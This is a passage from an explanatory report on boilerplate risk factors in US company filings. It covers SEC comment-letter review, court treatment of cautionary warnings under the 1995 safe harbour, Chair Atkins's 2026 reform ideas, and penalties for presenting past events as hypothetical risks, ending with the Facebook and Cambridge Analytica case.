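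In 2026, Donelson and colleagues urged the SEC to reconsider the summary requirement. The SEC was reviewing Regulation S-K again, and its chair was proposing further changes to risk factors. Companies asked the SEC to drop the requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Some commenters on the companies' side suggested a page limit instead, to force companies to choose their most important risks. The response to the 15-page threshold suggests that companies would keep to a page limit. But they would still choose what to cut, and a company that fears lawsuits has reason to keep broad warnings and delete details.

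## SEC staff review by comment letter

SEC staff review filings one at a time, so they can ask about details that a rule for every company cannot mention, such as one company's plant in Malaysia. When they think something is unclear or missing, they send the company a comment letter asking it to explain or change the text. The Division of Corporation Finance does this work with just under 300 people for more than 7,400 companies, according to a 2025 audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program*. The UK's Financial Reporting Council runs similar reviews.

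### How a review works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals, requires the SEC to review, at least once every three years, every company that regularly files reports. According to *More SOX* (2022), a post on the legal website TheCorporateCounsel.net, the division grew much larger and focused on accounting as a result.

When choosing which companies to review more often, the SEC must consider a company's size, the volatility of its share price, its importance to its sector of the economy, whether it has corrected its published accounts, and whether it is a young company with an unusual share price relative to its earnings. None of these factors concerns the quality of the writing. The SEC can also consider other factors it finds relevant, but it keeps these secret, so companies cannot tell whether vague text makes a review more likely. The audit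 found that only one of the division's nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen companies for extra reviews.

Staff then choose whether to examine the whole filing, only the financial statements and related discussion, or a single issue. The minimum review of an annual report covers the financial statements and related disclosures, so staff can meet the three-year requirement without studying the risk factors. Full reviews are uncommon. The offices for life sciences and for energy and transportation completed no full reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

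Before sending a letter, staff consider whether the missing information would be material to understanding the company and to an investment decision. Deloitte's *A Roadmap to SEC Comment Letter Considerations, Including Industry Insights* reports that staff reviewed about 3,400 companies in fiscal 2024 and that only about a quarter of these reviews led to a letter. In earlier years more than half usually did, according to research cited in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* (Ryans, 2021).

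The company normally has ten days to answer each comment in writing, though it can ask for more time. It may defend its text, supply more information, amend the filing or promise different wording next year. Staff can respond with further comments, and the company can ask more senior officials, up to the division's director, to reconsider. Reviews took about 48 days on average from 2019 to 2023, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*.

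When staff have no more comments on an annual report, they confirm in a letter that the review is over. The SEC publishes both sides of the correspondence in EDGAR, its online database of filings, no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends (SEC, *Filing Review Process*, 2019).

### Asking for the missing facts

In April 2015, SEC staff wrote to Barnes Group, an American manufacturer, about boilerplate in its managers' discussion of results. Staff objected that the company had listed factors that "broadly affect your segments" without saying which trends its managers expected to have a material effect. Staff knew the managers had such expectations because they had shared some with investors and analysts on an earnings call six weeks earlier. The letter mentioned their expectations for revenue growth, exchange rates and pension costs, among other things. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary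 Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) opens with this letter.

Staff can make the same kind of request about risk factors. Suppose the invented pump maker's 10-K contains only its generic warning about third-party suppliers, but its chief executive has told analysts on a call that a single plant makes all the motors. Staff could quote this remark and ask the company to describe how much it depends on the plant. The company might respond with the specific paragraph from the first section. Or it might offer this:

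> We rely on third-party suppliers, including a single supplier for certain key components. Any interruption in supply could harm our business, financial condition and results of operations.

The new clause covers the fact staff raised but adds none of the figures. How much the text improves depends on whether staff accept the first revision or comment again.

Staff review also depends on what staff already know. Managers have information that reviewers lack, and a vague sentence reveals little of it. Li and colleagues found more than 700 exchanges between 2004 and 2019 in which staff had used earnings calls to narrow this gap. The share of companies that received a letter citing a call rose from about 0.4% in 2004 to a peak of 11.6% in 2014. More than 60% of the questions concerned the managers' discussion of results.

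Companies whose comment letters cited a call said less on later calls, and covered fewer topics, than similar companies whose letters did not. Their share prices also took longer to reflect earnings news. Staff may therefore get more specific text into the 10-K, but investors may lose specific information that managers used to volunteer on calls.

### What staff can and cannot compel

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (2019) explains that a company must keep answering until staff are satisfied. But it doesn't have to adopt any particular wording. The SEC acknowledges that a company's explanation or analysis will often settle a comment, so the disclosure may stay unchanged. The reviewers also cannot fine anyone, because a separate Division of Enforcement handles sanctions.

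SEC staff can delay a securities offering but not a 10-K. For a 10-K, the pressure on companies comes from the burden of a continuing exchange with the staff and from Item 1B of the form, which requires larger companies to disclose material comments that have been unresolved for a long time.

Companies usually comply with staff comments. Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews*, a blog post for compliance officers, describes the more likely response to a comment as "OK, fine, whatever". A company that responds this way will change its text, but it has no reason to change more than staff ask for.

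Even after a review, the SEC does not vouch for what the company writes. If the pump maker claimed to have eleven weeks of stock when it had six, a reviewer reading the 10-K would probably not notice.

### Whether companies that received letters improved

SEC comment letters about risk factors lengthened companies' risk factors by an estimated 9.88% and shortened the 10-K as a whole by 2.77%, according to *The effect of a risk Securities Exchange Commission comment letter* (Papa, Rossi and colleagues, 2024). The study compared 208 companies that received such letters between 2012 and 2016 with 197 similar companies that did not. It measured each group's change from the year before the reviewed filing to the year after it, so that trends common to both groups would cancel out.

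The error in analysts' forecasts of these companies' earnings also fell by about 1%, but the improvement did not depend on how much text the companies had added. Papa and colleagues conclude that the additions may have been too generic to help analysts.

That is plausible, but length is a poor measure of what a company added. The pump maker could write "We hold eleven weeks of stock" in six words, while analysts might learn nothing from a page of standard warnings. A word count also cannot distinguish a good short answer from a weak one. The researchers did not identify what else about the letters might have improved the forecasts. Analysts may have learned from the published correspondence, where companies often explain more than they put in the 10-K.

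Papa and colleagues' review of earlier research shows mixed results for other subjects. Companies disclosed more business segments after receiving letters about their segment reporting, and analysts' forecasts improved. Forecasts of companies' tax rates became less accurate after letters about tax. Companies that received letters about cybersecurity wrote longer and clearer passages on it the following year.

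In 2021 and 2022, SEC staff sent companies comment letters about climate change. In *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, Cong, Li and colleagues measured companies' climate disclosures using a list of two-word phrases associated with climate change. Companies that received a letter disclosed more about climate risks in their next 10-K. The increase was larger for companies more exposed to climate change and for those whose share prices reacted more negatively when the SEC published the letter.

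Counting phrases has the same weakness as counting words, because a company can score higher by adding more of the generic climate subcaptions that Kingsley and colleagues found. But Cong and colleagues also found that the 10-Ks diverged less from the companies' own social responsibility reports. This is better evidence of a real improvement, because it suggests that companies made the two accounts more consistent. As in the Barnes case, a company can hardly call a fact secret or unimportant if it has already published it elsewhere.

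Agencies that rate companies' environmental performance disagreed less about companies after they received comment letters, and those companies hired more people with environmental skills. The researchers interpret the hiring as an effort to meet the staff's requests. But the SEC's March 2022 proposal for detailed climate disclosure rules also gave companies a reason to hire such people.

### The 2007 review of executive pay

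Staff can also review one subject across many companies. In 2006 the SEC adopted rules that required companies to discuss and analyse how they paid their top executives. The following year, staff reviewed the first disclosures of 350 companies and found that many described their procedures at length but gave little analysis. Staff asked these companies how and why they had arrived at particular amounts. Staff also asked for the performance targets behind bonuses, unless a company could show that disclosing them would cause competitive harm.

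In October 2007 the staff published a summary of these comments, so companies they had not reviewed could see what was missing. The individual letters were useful to drafters too. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2008), they were hard to find on the SEC's website, but a legal publisher offered a searchable database of staff letters sorted by topic.

Ryans classified comment letters by topic and found a significant increase in comments on executive pay from 2008 to 2010, which he attributes to the SEC's enforcement of the new rules. The increase suggests that many companies still hadn't supplied the analysis after the campaign's first round, though it may partly reflect how many pay disclosures staff chose to read.

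Companies could also satisfy the request for analysis more easily in form than in substance. A company can explain why it chose an amount by writing that its directors considered the executive's experience and market conditions, but that explanation would fit almost any executive at any company. A request for a performance target is harder to evade because the answer is a number.

### Effects on companies that received no letter

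SEC staff write to only a minority of companies each year, so the value of a letter depends partly on whether other companies react to it. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) tested this with risk factors in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*. They measured how much companies that had received no letter changed their risk factors the following year. They used cosine similarity, which compares word counts much as McClane's measure did. Here, a lower score between one year's text and the next means more rewriting.

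Companies that received no letter revised their own risk factors more if staff had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. But revisions don't necessarily make the text more specific. If the leading maker of infusion pumps revised its warning about suppliers, for example, its competitors might copy the new version.

Brown and colleagues therefore also measured company-specific text. They removed much of the wording that was general or common to the industry and treated what was left as company-specific, so copying an industry leader's new warning should add little to this measure. After staff commented on an industry leader, companies that had not received a letter disclosed more company-specific information the following year. Those that became more specific were then less likely to receive comments on their own risk factors.

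This is the best evidence that letters can reduce boilerplate at companies that don't receive them, but there is another possible explanation. Staff may write to a leading company because of an event that affects its whole industry, such as a shortage of an important component. That event would also give competitors something new and specific to disclose, even if none of them had read the letter.

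The effect probably spreads through the publication of the letters, with help from advisers. Deloitte and other accounting firms publish regular guides to what SEC staff have been asking. When a client receives a letter, its auditor can also learn of it before the SEC publishes it, and use that knowledge when advising other companies.

### Comparison with peers

Each of the nine industry offices reviews similar companies, which makes some omissions easier to spot. If two pump makers name the plant that makes their motors, a reviewer can ask a third why it doesn't, but the omission looks normal when none of them names a plant. This may help explain why *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* found that standardised risk factors attract fewer comment letters.

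Staff can therefore end up enforcing the industry's usual practice, even when that practice is vague. One way to avoid this is to send a comment letter to the industry leader. If the leader adds specific facts and some rivals follow, a generic warning that used to look normal stands out.

### What staff miss while they ask about something else

Reviewers have limited time, so a question on one subject may mean less attention to another. *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight* (Hills, Kubic and Mayew, 2020) looks for this effect in letters about companies' business with countries that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and Syria. The share of comment letters mentioning such business rose from 2% in 2005 to 12% in 2018.

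To find out what staff had missed, the researchers checked whether companies later restated the accounts under review. They counted an error as caught if staff had asked about the same topic and the company restated during the review or within 135 days. When a letter also raised state sponsors of terrorism, staff were 44% to 65% less likely to catch an error. Such letters were less likely to mention accounting or the managers' discussion of results.

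Companies with complicated international operations may be more likely to do business in these countries, and their errors may also be harder to find. The researchers used several methods to reduce this problem, including comparing matched companies, and the association remained, but they caution that they cannot show cause and effect.

When they repeated the analysis with comments on other, ordinary risk factors, they found no association with missed errors or with fewer accounting questions. So the study does not support the idea that asking companies for more specific risk factors generally takes staff attention away from checking their accounts.

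Expertise may explain the difference better than time alone. As letters about terrorism became more common, the division's workforce shifted from accountants towards lawyers. Review teams caught more errors when they had more accountants and fewer when they had more lawyers. A regulator that asks about a new subject may therefore need people with different skills, even if its total staff stays the same.

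Lack of time still makes reviews worse. Li and colleagues found that staff were less likely to cite an earnings call when they were busy, for example when the official in charge had many reviews to oversee. Checking a 10-K against what managers have said elsewhere is one of the few ways to find out that a vague passage hides a fact the company knows, but a busy reviewer can easily skip it.

### Staff and letters in 2025 and 2026

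SEC staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or about 11 per employee per year. They also reviewed 3,352 filings for securities offerings, mergers and shareholder votes. The review programme had 299 staff in early 2025, and 27 of them had left or agreed to leave by August. More than a third of the workforce had been eligible for retirement or early retirement that February. The SEC Office of Inspector General noted that the programme generally completes fewer annual-report reviews when it has fewer staff.

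The number of exchanges about annual and quarterly reports had already fallen over the previous decade, as figures from the data provider Audit Analytics show. Jenkins (2026), in *Corp Fin Comment Trends*, reports them:

| Year | Exchanges started |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 |
| 2021 | 545 |
| 2022 | about 960 |
| 2023 | 1,074 |
| 2024 | 975 |
| 2025 | 423, incomplete |

The figure for 2025 includes only letters that the SEC had published by 6 March 2026, so it exaggerates the fall. But the number of letters had already fallen before that winter's publication delays. EY's *SEC Reporting Update highlights of trends in 2025 SEC staff comment letters* found fewer letters in the year to June 2025 than in either of the two previous years.

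In 2025, 33% of the comment letter exchanges between SEC staff and companies concerned results of operations, 28% business segments, and 26% financial measures that depart from standard accounting rules. Risk factors were not among the main subjects.

A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 then stopped all reviews. Dunshee (2026), in *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program*, reports that more than 1,000 registration statements had accumulated by the time the shutdown ended in November. Staff paused their annual-report reviews to work through the backlog. By March 2026 they had restarted these reviews and expected to meet the three-year minimum, but with fewer reviews than in earlier years.

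This order of priorities is understandable, because companies were waiting to sell securities and nobody waits for a 10-K review, but it means that 10-K reviews suffer first when staff are short of time. The SEC was also about five months behind in publishing letters in March 2026, so a company preparing its annual report that winter could not yet read many of the latest letters to its competitors. This delay probably weakened the letters' effect on companies that had received none.

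## Liability protection for specific warnings

Regulators can use comment letters to put pressure on companies with vague disclosures, but the letters don't reward companies for being specific. Congress tried to reward specificity in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Under the Act, a company that misses its own forecast can get an investor's lawsuit dismissed early if it gave a meaningful warning of what might go wrong. Congress said that boilerplate would not qualify, but judges have often accepted broad warnings.

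### The law before and after 1995

Investors often sue when a company misses a forecast and its share price falls. Before 1995, courts dealt with many of these lawsuits through the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which treats errors in a forecast as immaterial if it came with adequate warnings, because a reasonable investor would not have been misled about anything important. One leading case concerned bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus said the owners believed the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds, but warned that it had no operating history and faced strong competition. A federal appeals court ruled for Trump in 1993, but said that a blanket warning that an investment is risky would ordinarily be inadequate and that a warning must fit the particular forecast.

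The 1995 act put a similar rule into statute because Congress worried that lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The rule protects forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, in two ways, which lawyers call prongs.

The first prong protects a forecast if it is immaterial, or if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially". Courts typically dismiss claims based on such forecasts without asking what the managers knew.

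The second prong applies even if the warning was inadequate. Investors who sue for securities fraud must usually prove scienter, meaning that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. For a forecast, they must prove that whoever made it actually knew it was false or misleading. But a dispute about what managers knew can lead to discovery, in which the company has to hand over internal documents at great expense. Companies therefore prefer to win by showing that their warnings were adequate.

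The act applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't protect companies from the SEC. It also excludes IPOs and financial statements, where companies still rely on the older doctrine.

Congress did not define "meaningful". The conference report that accompanied the act said that warnings should name specific, important risks, but that a company could keep its protection without having named the factor that made its forecast wrong. Suppose the invented pump maker forecasts 15% growth, warns about its single plant in Malaysia, and then misses the forecast because of a port strike. According to the conference report, the company should not lose its protection merely because it didn't warn about port strikes. If judges followed this consistently, companies would have much less reason to write warnings that cover everything.

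### How appeal courts test a warning

In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court did follow it. Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, had published optimistic statements and then reported a large quarterly loss, much of it from writing down goodwill. Its warnings hadn't mentioned a write-down, but the court ruled for Ivax because the company had warned investors of risks about as serious as the one that occurred.

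*Asher v. Baxter International* (2004) was less favourable to companies. Baxter, which makes medical products, had forecast revenue growth in the "low teens" for 2002. Its shares fell from $43 to $32 after disappointing second-quarter results. Investors sued, saying Baxter had known about several problems, including the closure of two plants that made cheap dialysis products and a sterility failure that had destroyed batches of another product.

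The appeals court agreed that Baxter's warnings were not boilerplate, but it would not dismiss the case before discovery. The warnings had stayed the same while Baxter's risks changed, so they might have left out the risks its managers then considered most important. The judges could not know without seeing internal documents. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* notes that two legal commentators, Bloomenthal and Wolff, did consider the warnings boilerplate, because they seemed to cover as many generic factors as possible.

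*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) concerned a forecast the company made in May 2001, after losing $182 million on high-yield bonds in the first quarter. It told investors to expect substantially lower losses for the rest of the year, but in July it announced a further $826 million in losses. Its warning had mentioned that the high-yield sector might deteriorate. A different appeals court found this too vague, and pointed out that the wording had not changed even though managers had received worrying new information. American Express still won under the second prong, because the investors had not presented enough facts to suggest that its managers knew the forecast was false.

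Under the *Baxter* and *Slayton* (American Express) rulings, courts check whether a company's warnings changed when its risks did. This is a good way to detect boilerplate, since a company can copy a specific-looking list from one year to the next. But the safe harbour is meant to end weak cases early, and the test is hard to apply at that stage because the judge doesn't yet know what the managers knew. The *Slayton* court was unsure how to apply the first prong to a company that leaves out a major risk it knows about, and suggested that Congress might clarify the law.

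The second prong also reduces the benefit of a specific warning, because a company with a vague one can still win if investors can't show that its managers knew the forecast was false. A specific warning mainly helps the company win sooner and with more certainty, and even that is doubtful after *Asher*.

Broad warnings carry little legal risk of their own. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy". Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a federal judge who said in 2024 that rulings sustaining fraud claims over the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon". The main exception is a warning that presents a past event as hypothetical. Ervine (2026), writing on TheCorporateCounsel.net, says a company that gives such a warning may also lose the safe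 harbour.

### The reasons judges give

Three rulings are too few to show how most judges treat warnings. For *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu read more than 500 opinions from 1996 to 2015 in which judges decided whether to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. In more than 80% of these, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warnings. The table, from the paper's 2018 draft, covers 409 such rulings. Some judges gave more than one reason.

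| Reason for accepting the warning (264 rulings) | Times cited |
|---|---|
| It met the legal requirement to warn of risks that could change results | 94 |
| It was specific, detailed or tailored to the company | 57 |
| It included the risk that materialised | 56 |
| No clear explanation | 47 |
| It was long or listed many risks | 30 |
| It resembled wording that earlier courts had accepted | 13 |
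| Other | 12 |

| Reason for rejecting the warning (145 rulings) | Times cited |
|---|---|
| It left out a material risk | 51 |
| It left out facts and so was misleading | 46 |
| No warning came with the forecast | 35 |
| It was vague, boilerplate or unspecific | 35 |
| The events it warned of were already happening | 20 |
| Other | 12 |

Judges sometimes enforce what Congress said about boilerplate, but they cited vagueness in only about a quarter of the rulings against companies, and omissions far more often. They also credited 56 companies with warning of the exact risk that materialised, although the law does not require companies to have done so. A lawyer who reads these opinions has good reason to add another risk and less reason to describe the existing ones more precisely.

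Some judges also treated length or familiar wording as evidence of quality. One accepted Motorola's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another approved the warnings of Fusion-io, a technology company, because they were "virtually identical" to wording that an appeals court had already accepted. Cazier and colleagues describe many of the rulings as largely ad hoc, with no objective standard for how specific a warning must be.

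### Whether specific warnings do better in court

To test this statistically, Cazier and colleagues took 144 lawsuits from 2006 onward and analysed the risk factors in each company's 10-K from the period the lawsuit covered. They measured specificity by the usual count of names and figures, and standardisation by the share of words in sentences that used three-word phrases common among industry peers. They compared each company's specificity and length with those of the most similar company in the same industry.

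Judges were less likely to reject the warnings of companies with longer and less specific risk factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unspecific wording was associated with a 13.7% lower probability of rejection, and the same move in length with a 7.6% lower probability. Standardised wording made no significant difference. Over the full period from 1996, the odds of dismissal were about one-seventh as high when the judge rejected the warning.

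The size of these effects is quite uncertain. The two percentages come from a statistical model that also controls for industry, year, court circuit and twenty topics, which is a lot of controls for 144 lawsuits. The researchers left the topics out of their main model because so many controls could make it fit chance patterns. With the topics included, the result for length was only marginally significant, though the result for specificity was strong.

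The specificity result also came mainly from names of people, organisations and places, and much less from figures such as amounts, dates and percentages. So the study gives the pump maker little reason to think that disclosing "eleven weeks of stock" would weaken its defence. Naming the plant's owner might weaken it, if judges read a warning about one supplier as not covering the others. The study does not test that explanation directly.

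A more basic problem is that the sample contains only companies that investors sued. Suppose 100 companies with specific warnings and 100 with vague ones miss their forecasts. Lawyers sue only 10 of the companies with specific warnings, choosing those whose warnings have an obvious gap, and judges reject 5 of the 10 warnings. Lawyers sue 40 of the companies with vague warnings, and judges reject 12 of the 40. The court records would make vague warnings look safer, because judges rejected 30% of them and 50% of the specific ones. But specific warnings would be safer overall, since only 5 of the 100 companies that used them lost their protection, compared with 12 of the 100 that used vague ones.

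The bias could also run the other way, since lawyers may sue over vague warnings only when the rest of their case is strong. Another problem is that the researchers measured the whole risk factor section, while a judge considers the warnings that bear on a particular forecast. Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal, because risk factors with more boilerplate may be better in unmeasured ways.

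The study therefore can't show that a company would gain by making its warnings vaguer. It does cast doubt on whether courts reward specific warnings as Congress intended. If courts did so strongly and consistently, some sign of it should appear even among companies that investors sued, unless the selection of those companies hides it.

The final version of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, published in 2021, adds evidence that after a judge accepts a company's risk factor wording, other companies in its industry borrow that wording more often. Rulings on risk factors also lead these companies to lengthen their own. This is probably the study's most important finding about boilerplate, because it doesn't depend on whether vague text wins cases. Every drafter in the industry can see from a published ruling which words are safe, so the rule encourages copying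 even though Congress meant it to encourage tailored warnings.

### What SEC staff question

The study's second sample covers comment letters from 2005 to 2015. It contains 33,725 annual reports, about 1,600 of which drew a letter about risk factors. Standardised risk factors drew fewer of these letters. Length had no significant effect, and specificity had none once the researchers considered all three measures together.

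Standardisation had a small effect. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the probability of a letter by about 0.5%. If this means percentage points, the drop is roughly a tenth of the average probability, which was just under 5%. The result held among only those companies that had received a letter on any subject, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because staff had not reviewed some companies.

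Wording common across all industries was not significantly linked to letters in either direction. The SEC tells companies to leave out generic risks, but its staff do not seem to have singled out companies whose wording was generic in this sense.

When staff did write to companies about risk factors, they most often asked for more specific information about something the company had already disclosed. They made this request 84 times in a random sample of 200 letters. They also asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only seven times. Like judges, they were much more concerned about missing information than about superfluous information.

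### Atkins's two ideas

In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins suggested two ways to shorten risk factors in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. He was a commissioner in 2005, when the SEC extended the requirement to disclose them to annual reports. He recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but risk factors had become "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He said the remedy depends on the purpose of risk factors.

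If the main purpose of risk factors is to inform investors, the SEC or the company itself could publish a separate list of risks that apply to most companies in most industries, such as new laws, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. A company could refer to the list in its annual report and add only the risks particular to it. Atkins compared the list to the general terms and conditions of a contract.

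If boilerplate warnings mainly serve as a legal defence, the SEC could create a new safe harbour. Companies would not be liable under some or all of the anti-fraud rules for failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are "reasonably likely to affect most companies". In theory, a company that no longer feared being sued for not mentioning a pandemic or trade war could drop the warning.

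The shared list would shorten filings, but it might not change what lawyers advise. A list written to suit most companies in most industries is boilerplate, and Congress said in 1995 that boilerplate would not count as a meaningful warning. Unless a new rule settled whether the list counts, a cautious company would refer to it and keep its own generic warnings as well.

The new safe harbour deals more directly with the fear of lawsuits, which the evidence from court rulings suggests is largely a fear of omitting something. But it would cover only omissions. A company that publishes a forecast would still need meaningful warnings to use the first prong of the 1995 act, so it might keep its warning about trade wars. Neither idea offers companies anything extra for writing specific warnings. Atkins is relying on them to use the freed space or attention for risks specific to them.

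### The replies

Companies liked the safe harbour. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the SEC to adopt one for events that would affect most companies, Bloomberg Government reports. Others wanted to go further. Nasdaq asked the SEC to state that risk factors concern only the future. The law firm Jones Day proposed treating them as managers' opinions, so that investors would have to prove that managers did not believe what they wrote or had omitted facts. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the liability of company directors, said a safe harbour could reduce "event-driven" lawsuits, which follow widely reported misfortunes, but that Atkins had not explained how it would work.

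The most detailed criticism comes from Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026), in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*. All three work at Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that sues companies on behalf of investors, so a wider safe harbour would threaten their business. They still raise fair questions about what counts as a publicised event, how many companies "most" means, and whether a company must disclose a general risk that threatens it in an unusual way. Krysa, whose analysis is friendlier to the proposal, also expects courts to disagree about which events are likely to affect most companies.

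The question about unusual exposure is the most serious. A trade war affects nearly everyone, but a pump maker that imports every motor from Malaysia may have far more to lose than a software company. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, told the SEC that for risks common across industries, investors most need to know how each company is exposed and what its contingency plans are. A safe harbour that covered all the effects of a publicised event would protect companies that left out this information. One that covered only the general warning would avoid this, but companies and courts would then have to separate general effects from those specific to one company.

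Four law professors, Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard, studied the COVID-19 risk factors of 3,000 companies from 2020 to 2023 and found widespread "follow the leader" copying, according to Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*. Investors would have lost little if companies had left out the copied passages. But a broad safe harbour would also have let companies omit the detailed accounts of the pandemic that some of them gave.

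Ormsbee and colleagues also object that a test based on what worries managers would replace the reasonable investor's view of what is material with the company's own. They read a lot into one phrase in Atkins's speech, since he did not propose changing the legal test and says elsewhere in it that materiality should guide the rules. The objection applies better to Jones Day's proposal, which would treat the decision to leave out a risk as a subjective judgement.

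The Californian pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that text written out of fear of lawsuits doesn't help investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosure with a shared list. The New York City Comptroller's Office argued that the threat of lawsuits keeps disclosure honest: "Liability drives reliability". This argument supports punishing false statements more than it supports punishing omissions of what everyone already knows.

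The SEC took comments on Regulation S-K until 13 April 2026, but as of early December it did not appear to have proposed either idea as a rule. In November it proposed changes to the disclosure of executive and director pay. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 105, the rule on risk factors, among the parts of Regulation S-K it would amend.

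## Penalties for presenting past events as hypothetical risks

Companies rarely get into legal trouble for broad warnings, except for hypothetical-risk statements, which warn that something could happen when it already has. Investors have sued over such statements, and the SEC has penalised several companies for them, including Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019. Most boilerplate is vague but not misleading in this way, so these penalties don't apply to it.

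### How a true warning can mislead

Suppose a fire closes the Malaysian plant that makes the invented pump maker's motors. A month later, with the plant still closed, the company files its 10-K and repeats last year's risk factor:

> Any interruption in supply could harm our business, financial condition and results of operations.

The sentence is true, but investors will probably conclude that the motors are still arriving, because they would expect a company to mention an interruption that had already begun.

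Saying that something "could" happen doesn't always suggest that it hasn't happened already. A warning that an earthquake could damage an office in Tokyo doesn't imply that Tokyo has never had an earthquake. The pump maker's warning misleads because the fire is important and investors don't know about it.

Some lawyers reject this reasoning altogether. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that supported Facebook in court, argues that risk factors are inherently forward-looking and that reasonable investors don't take them as statements about the past. This fairly describes the section's purpose but is less convincing about how people read it, since an investor who wants to know how likely an interruption is would also want to know that one has started.

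US law treats the pump maker's warning as a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact that is "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading (Manatt, *The Bounds of Silence*).

### Half-truths and silence

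A company doesn't break the rule by saying nothing at all, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulphur, and an international regulation was about to restrict the use of such fuel in ships. Macquarie didn't discuss the regulation in its filings. When it announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Investors sued, arguing that Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which covers management's discussion of results, had required Macquarie to disclose the danger.

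The Court held that violating Item 303 is not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investors also had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court said that half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024). In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it. The Court did not explain how to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, which is the difficult question for risk factors.

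After *Macquarie*, the pump maker might be safer from private lawsuits if it never mentioned its suppliers. This conflicts with the system's aim of encouraging disclosure, but other rules limit the advantage of silence. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking Regulation S-K, as Powell (2024) notes in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements*. Investors can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if a registration statement leaves out required facts. And a company that omits a warning loses any protection the warning would have given its forecasts.

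### What investors and the SEC have to prove

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to prove six things:

- a false statement or misleading omission about a material fact
- scienter (intent or recklessness)
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the statement, which courts often presume if the shares trade in an efficient market
- a financial loss
- loss causation, meaning that the deception, rather than something else, caused the loss

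Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to present facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter before they can see any internal documents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. If the pump maker's lawyers copied last year's risk factor without knowing about the fire, carelessness may be the more likely explanation.

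The SEC can bring these cases more easily than private plaintiffs because it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and it can use provisions that don't require scienter. Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act cover misleading statements and deceptive practices in the sale of securities, and require the SEC to prove only negligence. Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies to file accurate reports, and the SEC can enforce it without proving any fault. These lower standards matter for boilerplate because a company can reprint an outdated warning without anyone intending to deceive.

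### Facebook's warning about user data

In 2014 and 2015, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's rules for app developers prohibited the sale. The SEC's complaint (2019) gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | Facebook's political advertising staff ask for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica is harvesting user data |
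| December 2015 | *The Guardian* reports on the quiz. The researcher and the firm confirm to Facebook that he transferred personality scores, and Facebook tells them to delete the data |
| January 2016 | Facebook's 10-K warns that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed" |
| June 2016 | The researcher tells Facebook that he also handed over names, birthdays, locations and page likes |
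| March 2017 | Facebook tells reporters that its investigation "has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing" |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies that it received the underlying data |
| March 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges the transfer |

Facebook repeated its hypothetical warning in three annual and six quarterly reports. By the time it acknowledged the transfer, more than 30 employees had learned of it, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups.

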